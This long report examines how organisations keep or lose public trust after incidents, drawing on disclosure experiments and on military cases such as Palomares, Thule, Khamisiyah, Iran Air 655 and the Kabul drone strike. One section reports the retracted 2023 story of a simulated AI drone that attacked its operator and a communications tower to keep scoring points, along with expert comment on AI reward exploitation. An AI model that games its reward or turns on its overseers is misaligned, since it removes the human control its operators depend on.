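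The experiment separates confidence in a product from confidence in the people who describe it, which the objection tends to merge. A public body that expects to need the public's trust in the next emergency has reason to accept some loss of confidence in the product to keep that trust. The loss can still do harm. If a vaccine is worth taking, some of the people put off by candour will fall ill, and the same could happen if a frank incident report puts people off a useful medical AI system. But the authorities in these experiments were disclosing a product's drawbacks, which is easier than confessing to their own misconduct, so the results don't show that a guilty company would keep its audience's trust by admitting what it did.

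### Revealing bad news first

Researchers use "stealing thunder" to mean revealing damaging information about oneself before anyone else does. Earlier studies in law, marketing and psychology generally found that audiences judge people who do this more favourably than people whom others expose. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explaining the confession itself also helps.

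In the main experiment, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about a politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some learned this from an oversight committee and others from the politician. In some versions, he also explained why he was confessing (he did not want to break the public's trust) or how he had found the problem (his team had investigated extensively). He returned the money in every version. In a combined analysis of this experiment and five others, either kind of explanation made the speaker seem more trustworthy and credible, but no more expert.

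The students could not verify either explanation. A politician who had confessed only because a journalist was about to publish could have given the same moral reasons, so those reasons should have moved the students very little. An account of how an organisation found a fault is potentially better evidence, because an investigator could compare it with dated alerts and messages, but the students gave credit without any such check. The effects of the two explanations also overlapped, as students who read about the investigation were about as convinced that the politician had thought carefully about morality as those who read his moral reasons.

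Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues note that crisis managers often avoid giving details early because they may have to change them later. While the facts are still uncertain, managers can instead explain how the problem came to light. They could also misuse this explanation by filling a statement with reassuring details about the confession and leaving out the failure.

Who benefits from disclosing bad news first is less clear. In *Softening the blow* (2013), self-disclosure considerably reduced the damage only for companies without a good reputation. When a company had a good reputation, it made no difference to consumers whether the company or a third party disclosed the news. One possible reason is that people already expect a well-regarded company to be honest, so they learn little from its candour.

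Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure is closer to what these experiments tested than OpenAI's that month, because Hugging Face had reported being attacked before OpenAI made its disclosure.

### Volunteering for inspection

An organisation can back up its statements by letting outsiders inspect it and accepting a penalty if they find deception. Economists call this posting a hostage, because the organisation loses something valuable if it misbehaves. Nakayachi and Watabe (2005), in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*, tested whether people care who proposed the arrangement.

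In one experiment, 198 Japanese students read a real news story about a well-known instrument maker that had recalled electric pianos because of a risk of electric shock. They then read that the company had accepted a committee of academics and consumer representatives, which could inspect the factory on demand and publish its findings, and had promised to close the factory if the committee detected deception. Half the students read that the company had volunteered these measures, and half that it had agreed to them after demands from the government and consumer groups. In both versions, the committee inspected repeatedly, found no problems and disbanded.

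Students who thought the offer was voluntary rated the company's honesty and concern for customers at 3.81 out of 5, compared with 2.77 among those who thought others had imposed it. They also rated its ability higher (3.54 compared with 2.94) and were less inclined to expect another incident. The difference was smaller among students who had disliked the company from the start.

The second experiment added a comparison group that read about no inspections. The 313 students read about a fast-food chain that had used chicken from Thailand during an outbreak of bird flu. Voluntary inspection again raised trust, but trust was no higher with imposed inspection than with none. In a third experiment, voluntary acceptance of inspections also affected how people behaved when their own interests were at stake.

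It makes sense to judge a company's motives by whether it volunteered for inspections, but it is harder to justify giving no credit at all for imposed ones, since the committee had the same powers and found the same thing. The students may have given none partly because the inspections had ended by the time they answered. The researchers chose this timing so that the ratings would reflect students' views of the company's character rather than the pressure it was under. A committee still at work might have reassured the students even if the government had imposed it. But Nakayachi and Watabe point out that Japanese consumers kept avoiding beef for a long time after the government greatly tightened controls in response to mad cow disease.

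In Slovic's research, the only event that substantially raised people's trust in a nuclear plant was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. That is far more power than most organisations would offer. The piano company's promise to close its factory was also severe, so these results don't show that a company would regain trust by inviting an advisory panel that can neither publish freely nor impose a penalty. Imposed inspection can still uncover a false account, so it is useful even if the public is neither grateful for it nor reassured by it.

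### From students to hostile audiences

The experiments probably predict the direction of people's responses better than their size. Several of the main patterns appeared in more than one setting. Bad news outweighed good news for both nuclear power and genetically modified food, and denial worked better than apology when either an American accountant or a Swedish energy company faced unproven charges of dishonesty. But a one-point difference on a seven-point scale, measured minutes after people read a story, is weak evidence of how many customers will leave a real company or how long they will stay away.

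The researchers also told participants things that outsiders rarely know. Kim and colleagues supplied an official verdict, and Nakayachi and Watabe stated which company had volunteered. After a real accident, the organisation itself often supplies the evidence on such points, and critics dispute it. A company may call an inspection voluntary even though it agreed only a week before a law would have required one. Victims can also use a real apology in a lawsuit, so a company's silence about blame may reflect its lawyers' advice as much as its character.

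Culture may also matter. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western settings and concluded that revealing bad news first may not work equally well everywhere. Using real cases is an advantage over studies of invented politicians, but six pairs are too few to separate the effect of culture from the many other ways crises differ.

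The biggest gap in the evidence concerns suspicious audiences. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), revealing bad news before others did worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was trying to persuade them. Many readers of an AI company's incident report are very aware of this, as the reactions to OpenAI's announcement showed. They may see a warm apology or an account of the company's moral reasoning as further evidence of spin. The students who already disliked the piano maker were harder to win over even with a costly offer, so a company facing committed critics should expect less from any of these methods than the average results suggest.

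## Military accidents disclosed late or in part

The participants in those experiments judged a statement within minutes of reading it. After a military accident, the official account can keep changing for decades, and people reread earlier versions in light of each new one. Three American accidents are documented well enough to trace these changes: the loss of a hydrogen bomb off Spain in 1966, a bomber crash in Greenland in 1968, and the demolition of nerve-agent rockets in Iraq in 1991. Each time, officials withheld some of what they knew and lacked information that outsiders assumed they had, sometimes because nobody had collected it.

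### Palomares, 1966

On 17 January 1966, an American B-52 bomber collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling over Spain, killing seven airmen. *Lessons from the Palomares nuclear accident* (Moran, 2009) describes how three of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs landed around the farming village of Palomares and the fourth fell into the Mediterranean. One of the three came down harmlessly by parachute, according to the Nuclear Museum. The conventional explosives in the other two went off and contaminated the surrounding farms, but there was no nuclear explosion.

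US officials denied press reports of a nuclear weapons accident while the Navy searched the coast with ships and two submarines, according to the University of Chicago's *Remembering the Palomares H-bomb Incident via History* (2016). On 2 March, 44 days after the collision, officials admitted that they were looking for a hydrogen bomb. *Admission by U.S* (1966), a short report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, called this the first official acknowledgement that a weapon was missing. Officials did not know where the bomb was, but they withheld what they did know, which was that they had recovered only three of the four.

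There were serious reasons for secrecy during the search. The bomb's design was secret, a Soviet vessel might have tried to reach it first, and General Franco's government wanted to hide that American aircraft were carrying nuclear bombs over other countries. These reasons justified hiding the bomb's design and likely position, but they were a poor defence for denying that it was missing. The Navy was acting on a tip from a Spanish fisherman who had seen something fall into the sea, and anyone on the shore could see the fleet. In an oral history published by ADST, an association that records diplomats' memories, an American diplomat recalled telling the admiral in charge that he had nothing classified out there except the bomb itself. The diplomat kept urging a more realistic press policy, partly because Communist broadcasts were already reaching the villagers.

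The search still succeeded after the admission made its target public. The Navy raised the bomb 80 days after the accident, according to Brookings' *The Palomares Broken Arrow, January 1966*, and 36 days after the admission.

The dispute over contamination lasted much longer. In the March announcement, officials said that the explosions had spread plutonium and uranium over an area of about 100 feet. Moran writes that the plutonium spread for miles, and the Americans eventually shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States. Disaster teams had been working in the fields for six weeks by the time of the announcement, so officials had less excuse for not knowing the extent of the contamination than they would have had in January. On 8 March, the American ambassador and a Spanish minister swam in front of the international press, which the U.S. Naval Institute describes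 as an attempt to calm fears. The swim offered little reassurance about the plutonium, which had fallen on farmland.

John Garmen, a retired sergeant and one of the airmen who cleaned up the fields, said he searched for the bombs without protective clothing or breathing equipment and later heard that the authorities had no record of any exposure to radiation. Forces News quotes a newspaper's account of a classified 1967 memo in which the US Atomic Energy Commission described the military's "sleeping-dog policy" of refusing to keep monitoring the airmen. If that account is right, the military had stopped collecting the relevant data, so officials could later say truthfully that they had no evidence of harm.

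### Thule, 1968

On 21 January 1968, another B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed a few miles from Thule Air Base in Greenland, which is Danish territory. Denmark's declared policy was to allow no nuclear weapons on its soil "under the present conditions". Sri Lanka Guardian's *Greenland's Nuclear Secret* (2025) explains that in 1957 the United States had asked whether Denmark would object to nuclear weapons being stored at Thule. The Danish prime minister, H. C. Hansen, replied with a vague paper that raised no objection, and he asked the Americans to keep it secret. Both sides took the reply as consent.

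After the crash, Danish ministers described their nuclear policy in terms that "differed markedly" from the American understanding, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* to its published records. The two governments took four months to negotiate a new agreement. The Danish public learned much more in 1995. *Denmark's Thulegate* recounts that declassified documents had revealed that the bomber was circling over the base to keep watch on a missile-warning radar. Former base workers who blamed the crash for their illnesses were also pressing for answers. The Danish government searched its files and, in June, gave parliament a four-page report confirming the flights.

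The radar mission was a reasonable military secret in 1968, but keeping Hansen's consent secret is harder to defend. That secrecy may have spared Denmark some Soviet pressure, but it also let Danish politicians avoid an argument with their own voters, whom the declared policy was meant to reassure. Even after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the Danish government did not review its files until the declassified documents and the workers' complaints forced it to.

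A separate dispute concerned whether the crash had destroyed all four bombs, as the American and Danish governments had always maintained. Danish media had raised the possibility of a missing bomb by 1987, and in 2008 the BBC reported that the United States had abandoned a nuclear weapon beneath the ice. Denmark's foreign minister asked the Danish Institute for International Studies to examine the documents. The resulting study, *The Marshal's Baton* (Christensen, 2009), concluded that "there is no bomb, there was no bomb" and that the Americans had not been looking for one.

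The physical evidence for this is strong. Recovery crews found the gas reservoirs from the tail sections of all four weapons close to the point of impact, so none of the four was still a working weapon after the crash. The claim of a missing bomb was about one bomb's secondary, the second stage of a hydrogen bomb, because nobody could match any of the recovered secondary parts to that bomb's serial number. But many of the fragments had no number. Together, the recovered fragments weighed 94% as much as three secondaries. Christensen thought it much more likely that the crews had found parts of all four secondaries, about 70% of the total, than nearly every piece of three that had shattered across the ice.

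The Copenhagen Post's *Broken Arrow meets Erin Brockovich in Thulegate at chemotherapists now* (2016) quotes a July 1968 instruction forbidding American officials to tell any foreign country that an underwater operation included a search for an "object or missing weapon part". Christensen inferred that the part was the uranium core of a bomb's secondary stage, perhaps 50 centimetres long. A small submarine made eleven dives that August without finding it. The Americans were not sure that it had sunk, or even that it had survived the crash.

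Christensen accuses the BBC of exaggerating the secrecy, since Danish officials had agreed to the underwater survey and the head of Denmark's atomic energy commission understood that it was a minor operation. This answers only part of the charge, because Danish officials could have approved a survey of the seabed without knowing what the submarine was sent to find. The July instruction suggests that the Americans wanted to keep that from them.

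Protecting weapon design was the best justification for secrecy at Thule. It covered the shape of the missing part, but also the amount of plutonium in each bomb, which left the official account open to doubt. The authorities said the accident involved about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Sceptics believed that four bombs of this kind needed about 24 kilograms, so they concluded either that one or more bombs had not exploded or that the contamination was worse than officials admitted. After weeks of fruitless enquiries, Christensen found the answer in the literature on disarmament and in two handwritten lines from a meeting in Washington in February 1968. Bombs of that period contained about 2 kilograms each, and these four contained roughly 7.5 kilograms in all. The official figure was much closer to the truth than the sceptics', but for four decades nobody could show this without revealing how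 the bombs were built.

### Khamisiyah, 1991

In March 1991, just after the Gulf War, American soldiers blew up a huge Iraqi ammunition depot at Khamisiyah. On 4 March they destroyed 37 bunkers, including Bunker 73, which Iraq later said had held 2,160 rockets filled with nerve agent. On 10 March they set charges on about 1,250 more rockets in an open pit, many of which contained the nerve agents sarin and cyclosarin. In its final account, the US Department of Defense says the soldiers were confident they were destroying only conventional weapons. They reported no detections of chemical agents and no symptoms.

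The soldiers had no warning, but other parts of the government had information that should have led to one. The Persian Gulf War Illnesses Task Force's *Khamisiyah* (1997), a chronology written for the head of the CIA, traces how that information was handled. In 1986 a secret source reported that Iraq was moving chemical weapons to Khamisiyah. One American database listed the depot under that name and another as Tall al Lahm, after a nearby town. Analysts had also come to expect chemical weapons in S-shaped bunkers, and Khamisiyah had none. When a new report with the depot's coordinates arrived in February 1991, an analyst thought it referred to a different site. The soldiers destroyed Bunker 73 on 4 March, and two days later CIA analysts warned the military that Iraqi chemical weapons might be unmarked.

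United Nations inspectors found the nerve-agent rockets in October 1991, and Iraq told them that Coalition forces had blown up the site. American officials circulated this claim within the government in November but doubted it, partly because Iraq had lied about its weapons before. In May 1992, a CIA officer drafted a paper suggesting that American troops had unwittingly destroyed chemical weapons, but the CIA could find no record that anyone sent it.

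For five years, the Department of Defense maintained that no chemical weapons had been present in the war zone and no American troops had been exposed. Concerns raised by two CIA analysts helped prompt a new review in 1995. In March 1996, an analyst heard a veteran on the radio describe demolitions at a place the analyst recognised as Khamisiyah. On 21 June 1996, the Pentagon announced that one of the bunkers its soldiers had destroyed there appeared to have contained chemical weapons.

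Palfreman, in *Was Khamisiyah a Cover-Up?*, judged that the CIA's account suggested "incompetence more than conspiracy". Incompetence is the less damaging explanation, so the CIA's word alone is not enough reason to accept it. But the task force published many of the underlying documents and corrected two accounts the CIA had given earlier in 1997 that did not match what the agency had known in 1986. For the years up to 1995, confusion explains the evidence reasonably well.

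It explains the Pentagon's later conduct less well. The Presidential Advisory Committee on Gulf War Veterans' Illnesses found that the department's investigators had Khamisiyah on their list by October 1995 but interviewed no possible eyewitnesses until June 1996, although they knew of documents that justified starting much sooner. The investigators would confirm an exposure only if the soldiers had shown physical symptoms, which ruled out low-dose exposures by definition. In November 1995, officials told staff declassifying documents for a public website to send sensitive ones to the investigators first, so that the investigators could prepare responses to "bombshell" reports. The department removed nearly 400 documents from the site in February 1996 because of CIA security concerns and did not restore them until that November.

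The CIA had a good reason to restrict the 1986 report, because Iraq would probably have killed the source. But the restriction also made the report hard for analysts to retrieve when they later needed it. Protecting the source cannot justify five years of public denial, because Iraq itself had declared the rockets to the United Nations in May 1991 and the denials concealed nothing from it. The source's safety also did not require giving officials time to prepare answers to damaging revelations.

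After the Pentagon acknowledged the demolition, it had to say how many troops were at risk. *Gulf War Illnesses* (2004), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, records how that estimate changed.

| Date | Estimate | Whom it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 1996 | None | Troops exposed to chemical agents |
| June 1996 | 300–400 | Troops who took part in demolishing Bunker 73 |
| September 1996 | 5,000 | Troops within 25 km of the depot |
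| October 1996 | 20,000 | Troops within 50 km |
| July 1997 | 98,910 | Troops under the plume projected by computer models |
| 2000 | 101,752 | Troops under the plume in revised models |

The Department of Defense's final account gives 100,752 for 2000, which differs by one digit. More importantly, the estimates count different things. The first counted participants, the next two were based on circles drawn on a map, and only the last two tried to track the gas. Someone reading the headlines would have seen a single number grow about 300-fold.

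The last two figures are also misleadingly close. The Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Report On Khamisiyah Demolitions* (2000) says that the new model added about 35,000 people whom officials had not previously placed in the exposure area. If the total rose by only about 3,000, some 32,000 others must have been removed, about a third of the people on the 1997 list.

GAO concluded that the department could not know who had been exposed. The nearest observations of surface wind came from 80 to 90 kilometres away. An expert panel called the CIA's early estimates of how much agent escaped, and how quickly, "essentially, guesses". Later tests used 32 rockets filled with a substitute chemical, in a different climate and at a different time of day from the original release. For the same event, two of the main models produced results that differed by factors of 5 to 1,000. The models had also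 been built mostly for short distances or immediate battlefield dangers, and GAO thought they placed the plumes too low.

The department combined several models but left out one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory. That model projected a larger plume drifting over Kuwait City and across the Gulf to Iran, while the department's projected plume went south and then west. The department's expert panel thought the Livermore model represented the atmosphere less accurately, which was a technical reason to exclude it. But leaving it out hid from veterans how much the projections differed.

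The department defended its method as cautious because it drew its boundary around the areas projected by any of the models it used. That makes sense for deciding whom to warn, but researchers later used the method to study whether the gas made people ill, and it works badly for that. Suppose 20% of exposed troops and 10% of unexposed troops fell ill, and a third of each group were mislabelled. Researchers would find illness rates of about 17% and 13%, so a doubled risk would look like a 25% increase. GAO therefore rejected the government's finding that exposure had no link to hospital admissions or deaths. It added that better models would probably show a much larger hazard area, covering most of the places where troops were. That prediction is hard to reconcile with GAO's conclusion that the data were too poor for any further modelling to help.

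### When every revision goes up

Honest estimates also change, so a single increase proves little, but a run of increases is stronger evidence. Suppose an agency always gives its best guess, and the truth is as likely to be lower as higher. About half of its revisions should then go up, and five increases in a row, as at Khamisiyah, would happen about 3% of the time. An agency that habitually guesses low might revise upward 90% of the time, which would produce five increases in a row 59% of the time. A veteran who initially saw a 10% chance that the Pentagon habitually guessed low would put it at about 68% after the fifth increase, and would have good reason to expect the next figure to be higher too.

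This reasoning can be unfair to an honest agency. A count of confirmed cases can only rise as investigators find more, and the same is true of some of the AI incident counts that grew in 2026. The veteran's inference is sound only if the agency presented each figure as its best estimate of the total. The Pentagon could have avoided much of the damage in June 1996 by saying that the 300 to 400 were the soldiers at the bunker, that it did not yet know how far the gas had travelled, and that the final number could be far larger, a warning that later counts would have confirmed.

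The department published its most thorough estimates when its credibility was lowest. It released its first modelled figure in July 1997. That November, the House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *Gulf War Veterans' Illnesses* (1997) accused the department in its subtitle of continuing to "resist strong evidence" that toxic causes lay behind the veterans' illnesses. A month later, the Army's inspector general reported finding "no empirical evidence" that chemical weapons had been present during the demolitions, though the department's final account says they definitely were.

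Thule is the clearer example of a correct statement that people disbelieved, because later evidence supports the official claims about both the bombs and the plutonium. The disbelief had appeared in the Danish press by 1987, so the revelations of 1995 cannot have started it. But those revelations showed that Danish governments had misled the public about nuclear weapons in Greenland for decades, so their assurance about a missing bomb was weak evidence even though it was true. Officials needed another way to prove the claim, but the proof was classified.

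### What the archives could settle

Investigators can answer a question from archives only if somebody recorded the answer at the time. At Thule, crews had logged serial numbers and weights, and an official had noted the plutonium in the bombs. The Khamisiyah files show when intelligence officers received each warning, which largely settled who knew what. But the files could not show which soldiers breathed nerve agent, because nobody had measured the wind at the depot or reliably recorded every unit's location. The Palomares airmen face the same difficulty, and the decision to stop monitoring them made it worse.

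Releasing the documents was not enough either. In 1994 the US Department of Energy released 317 documents about the Thule crash, and the Danish government had copies. According to Christensen, no historian examined them systematically for the fate of the weapons until 2009. In the meantime, journalists drew dramatic conclusions from a few passages. One, written six days after the crash, described convincing evidence of explosions in "at least three" of the weapons. This was reasonable when the crews had barely started searching, but it was easy to misread as a final count. After the BBC quoted a former weapons designer on the failure to recover all the "components", a *New York Times* blog described the missing components as a missing H-bomb.

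Officials had also deleted words and whole paragraphs from the released documents. Christensen had to guess at some of the missing contents and conceded that parts of the study could not be irrefutable. That left room for people who wanted to keep doubting. Seven years later, The Copenhagen Post still described the BBC's evidence as "compelling".

Releasing documents cannot fill the gaps in the Khamisiyah measurements. The Department of Veterans Affairs accepted GAO's advice to stop using the plume models in health studies, but the Pentagon did not, and researchers were still using the models in 2026. *Effects of predicted Khamisiyah exposure on default mode network resting state functional connectivity*, a brain-imaging study of 41 veterans, acknowledges that research on people with confirmed sarin poisoning, such as victims of the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, offers better evidence of cause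 and effect.

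## First military statements that later evidence contradicted

In the Cold War and Gulf War cases, officials mostly withheld what they knew. Armed forces can also lose credibility by announcing a cause or justification within hours, before they have evidence for it. The first American statements after the US Navy shot down Iran Air Flight 655 are a well-documented example.

### Iran Air Flight 655

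On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained the shooting to reporters the same day, relying on the crew's account. A Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty then compared that account with data the ship's combat system had recorded automatically.

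| | What officials first said | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner's route | Outside the commercial corridor | Inside the corridor |
| Altitude | Descending towards the ship | Climbing since take-off |
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |
| Identity | Signals suggested an F-14 fighter | It was sending a civilian code |
| Ship's position | International waters | Iranian territorial waters |

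The Pentagon published the inquiry's findings on 19 August, 47 days after the shooting, and they corrected the first four claims. The fifth went uncorrected for four years, until *Newsweek* and ABC's *Nightline* reported in July 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. Crowe, by then retired, acknowledged this on television but rejected the charge of a cover-up.

The first four errors look like honest mistakes. Fogarty's team concluded that crew members under stress had unconsciously distorted what their instruments showed to fit the attack they expected. Some called out a falling altitude while the recorded altitude was rising. The military signal probably came from another aircraft, on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The error about the ship's position is harder to excuse, because the Navy had the data to establish the position and it affected how strong the claim of self-defense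 was.

The route, descent, speed and signal that the Vincennes reported in July 1988 must have seemed to confirm one another. If each were three times as likely to come from an attacking fighter as from an airliner, four independent signs would multiply the odds of an attack by 81. But all four came from one crew that already believed it was facing a fighter, so together they may have been little stronger as evidence than any one alone. A nearby frigate, the Sides, had tracked the aircraft climbing. Officials in Washington could have learned more by calling that ship than by getting a fifth detail from the Vincennes.

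### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota it had followed for about eight hours. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced that it had removed an imminent threat to the airport from the local branch of Islamic State. CENTCOM said it was "confident" it had hit the right target, cited large secondary explosions as a sign that the car had held explosives, and said it had no indications of civilian deaths. Later that day it acknowledged reports of civilian deaths but suggested that the explosives in the car might have caused them. On 1 September General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the attack a "righteous strike".

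The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. On 10 September *The New York Times* published a video investigation that included security camera footage of Ahmadi and colleagues loading containers of water into the car at the group's office. Weapons experts who studied pictures of the courtyard where the missile struck found no sign of a second large explosion. A week later, 19 days after the attack, the head of CENTCOM admitted that the strike had been a mistake and had killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

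The Air Force's inspector general then reviewed the strike, blamed failures of communication and intelligence, and found no misconduct or negligence that warranted discipline. POGO's *The Bunker*, a newsletter from a group that monitors government, quotes his view that the decision "was not unreasonable" and criticises the military for withholding the written record behind it. Without that record, outsiders could not judge how reasonable the decision was.

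In January 2023, the *Times* reported on 66 partly redacted pages of the record that it had obtained by suing. Analysts had warned within minutes that the strike might have killed civilians, and within three hours they had assessed that at least three children were dead. The military had that assessment three days before Milley called the strike righteous. The documents made the military's early confidence look much worse than the mistake alone did, though they did not show that anyone had knowingly targeted an aid worker.

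### How a guess becomes an official fact

The false statements about the airliner and the Toyota arose in similar ways. The people who have just used force write the first report, which may be a spokesperson's only evidence for some hours. They fired because they believed there was a threat, so they describe what they believed. A busy headquarters can easily drop a qualification such as "appeared to" when it shortens the report for a public statement.

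After a strike, officials look for evidence that they were right. In Kabul they took a fireball as proof of a bomb, but the military later thought a propane tank beside the car was the most likely source. If missile strikes on ordinary cars often produce similar fireballs, this one was weak evidence. The lack of civilian casualty reports was even weaker evidence, because the United States had nobody at the house to check for casualties.

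The more claims an early statement contains, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If it contains five independent claims, each 85% likely to be true, there is only a 44% chance that all five are. A spokesperson can therefore be right to feel fairly sure of each claim and still be more likely than not to publish an error.

Once a general has vouched for a statement, withdrawing it becomes embarrassing, and subordinates have a reason to interpret new evidence in its favour. The Vincennes correction depended on data from the ship's combat system, and the Kabul correction depended on footage from the aid group's camera. Nobody had made either recording to defend the decision. The Navy owned the ship's data and could have withheld it, but it could not have suppressed the aid group's footage.

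### The AI drone that never attacked its operator

In a 2023 US Air Force case, by contrast, the alarming first account was false and the reassuring correction was probably true. At a London conference that May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the service's chief of AI test and operations, described training an AI-controlled drone "in simulation" to destroy missile sites. In his account, the drone earned points for each kill, so it killed the operator who sometimes told it to hold fire. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the operator's communication tower.

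According to Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, the story spread around the world on 1 June and the correction came a day later. Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson said the service had run no such simulation.

Specialists had doubted the story from the start, including Paul Scharre, an analyst who once worked on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy. He told DefenseScoop in *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* that AI systems trained by reward often exploit loopholes, and gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before losing. But he said they rarely do this because they understand their situation and turn on whoever controls them.

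Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, thought the retraction made no difference to people who already distrusted the military's use of AI, because Hamilton's words had confirmed their worst fears. No survey tested this impression, but there are good reasons why a listener might have doubted the denial. The Air Force would have denied the test whether or not it had happened, so the denial by itself had a likelihood ratio close to 1. It also contradicted a detailed account from the officer in charge of such tests, who had seemed to be admitting something embarrassing. People usually trust admissions more than reassurances, and in this case that misled them.

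Hamilton also said that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Many critics of autonomous weapons agreed, and Wood complains that they kept citing the story as proof that new laws were urgently needed. Their argument was about what such weapons might do, so it hardly depended on whether this test had taken place.

The Air Force could have supported its denial by naming the outside source of the thought experiment, so that anyone could look it up and check its date. Shanahan wanted the service to let Hamilton answer questions from 20 defence reporters. When DefenseScoop asked for an interview, a spokesperson replied only that the service had clarified the remark quickly.

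Wood's larger worry is that outrage over failed tests will lead developers to hide them. In 2007 the computers on six F-22 fighters crashed as the aircraft crossed the international date line. Wood suggests that a manufacturer afraid of scandal could have kept its aircraft away from the line, leaving pilots to discover the fault in combat. The danger is real, but secrecy about tests also leaves the public unable to tell a true denial from a false one.

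### A tanker lost over Iraq

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 12 March a KC-135 refuelling aircraft crashed in western Iraq, killing all six people aboard. That day, in *Loss of U.S. KC-135 Over Iraq* (2026), U.S. Central Command said that two aircraft were involved, that the incident had occurred in "friendly airspace", and that neither hostile nor friendly fire was to blame. It was still searching for survivors. The next day, in *Six Confirmed Deceased in Loss of U.S. KC-135 Over Iraq* (2026), it said the circumstances were under investigation and still ruled out both hostile and friendly fire.

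The second aircraft, also a KC-135, had landed with a badly damaged tail after the two collided. Two months later, Ryan, Youssef and Harris wrote in *The Atlantic* article *What the Pentagon Didn’t Say About a Deadly Crash* that the first intelligence reports had been less clear. Two current officials and one former official said the government had detected anti-aircraft fire from Iran-backed militias nearby at about the time of the collision, and that the pilots might have been taking evasive action. CENTCOM's leaders had more highly classified information that convinced them the reports were wrong. They thought the sensors might have picked up missiles aimed at ground targets.

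CENTCOM may well be right about the cause. Iraqi officials also called the crash an accident, and military officials expected the Air Force's investigation, still unfinished in May, to find an "avoidable mishap" by pilots in crowded airspace. But some past findings that blamed a crew were wrong. Outsiders also cannot examine the classified information, and the public did not learn in March that there was any conflict to resolve.

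The phrase "friendly airspace" is harder to defend. The State Department counted more than 600 militia strikes on American sites in Iraq between the start of the war and May. One official told Ryan and colleagues that a militia missile had narrowly missed a tanker in the same area early in the war, but CENTCOM disputed this. The phrase may have been true diplomatically, since the Iraqi government was a partner of the United States, but readers would naturally have taken it to mean that the aircraft had been safe from attack.

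None of this reporting attributes the collision to AI.

### Three fighters shot down over Kuwait

U.S. Central Command's account of an earlier loss was more careful at first. Three F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March, and all six crew members survived. The same day, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to an "apparent friendly fire incident". Its next paragraph omitted "apparent" and stated that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot the jets down.

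Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that, by 3 March, people familiar with the incident were saying that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was suspected and that a ground-based missile was no longer the leading theory. Videos online appeared to show one of the F-15s spiralling down with its tail fins missing. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. CENTCOM declined to comment on the Kuwaiti aircraft, citing the investigation.

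The central claim of friendly fire has held up. Kuwait accepted it at once, and in September the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*). That listing adds little evidence, since it may simply repeat the military's account. The term "air defences" can include fighters, so the new reporting contradicted people's assumptions about the statement more than the statement itself.

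Commentators linked this incident to AI without evidence. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026) had a headline about "the Peril of AI Systems", but the article discussed ordinary questions about missile software, training and the transponders that identify friendly aircraft. It conceded that the public might never learn whether software or people had failed.

### The school in Minab

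In the gravest case, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab on the first day of the war. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. Others have put the toll at 175 or more.

At first, the military said almost nothing that evidence could contradict. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating. President Trump blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The reports of Trump's first claim give no evidence for it.

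Evidence against it soon accumulated. Reuters reported that experts thought a video showed an American Tomahawk missile hitting the area (*US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated data*, The Times of Israel). On 11 March, 11 days after the strike, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Two officials familiar with the inquiry confirmed that finding to The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). The public learned all of this through anonymous sources.

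The military knew more than it said publicly. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that, according to a US official, the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, though it took time to verify Iran's account. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, which walled it off more than a decade ago. One analyst had identified it as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who drew up targets did not know. At Khamisiyah, too, the files contained a warning that never reached the soldiers who needed it.

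In late June Trump still said "I don't think it was us", and Hegseth promised the report "when the appropriate time is right". Investigators had delivered their findings to CENTCOM in April, according to KEYT, and an official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed more study. That may explain why a full account of causes took longer, but not why the Pentagon could not confirm whose missile it was. In October, advisers to Hegseth told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Crust News in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published the report on 23 October, 237 days after the strike, whereas it had admitted the Kabul error within 19 days.

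### What is known about AI and the school strike

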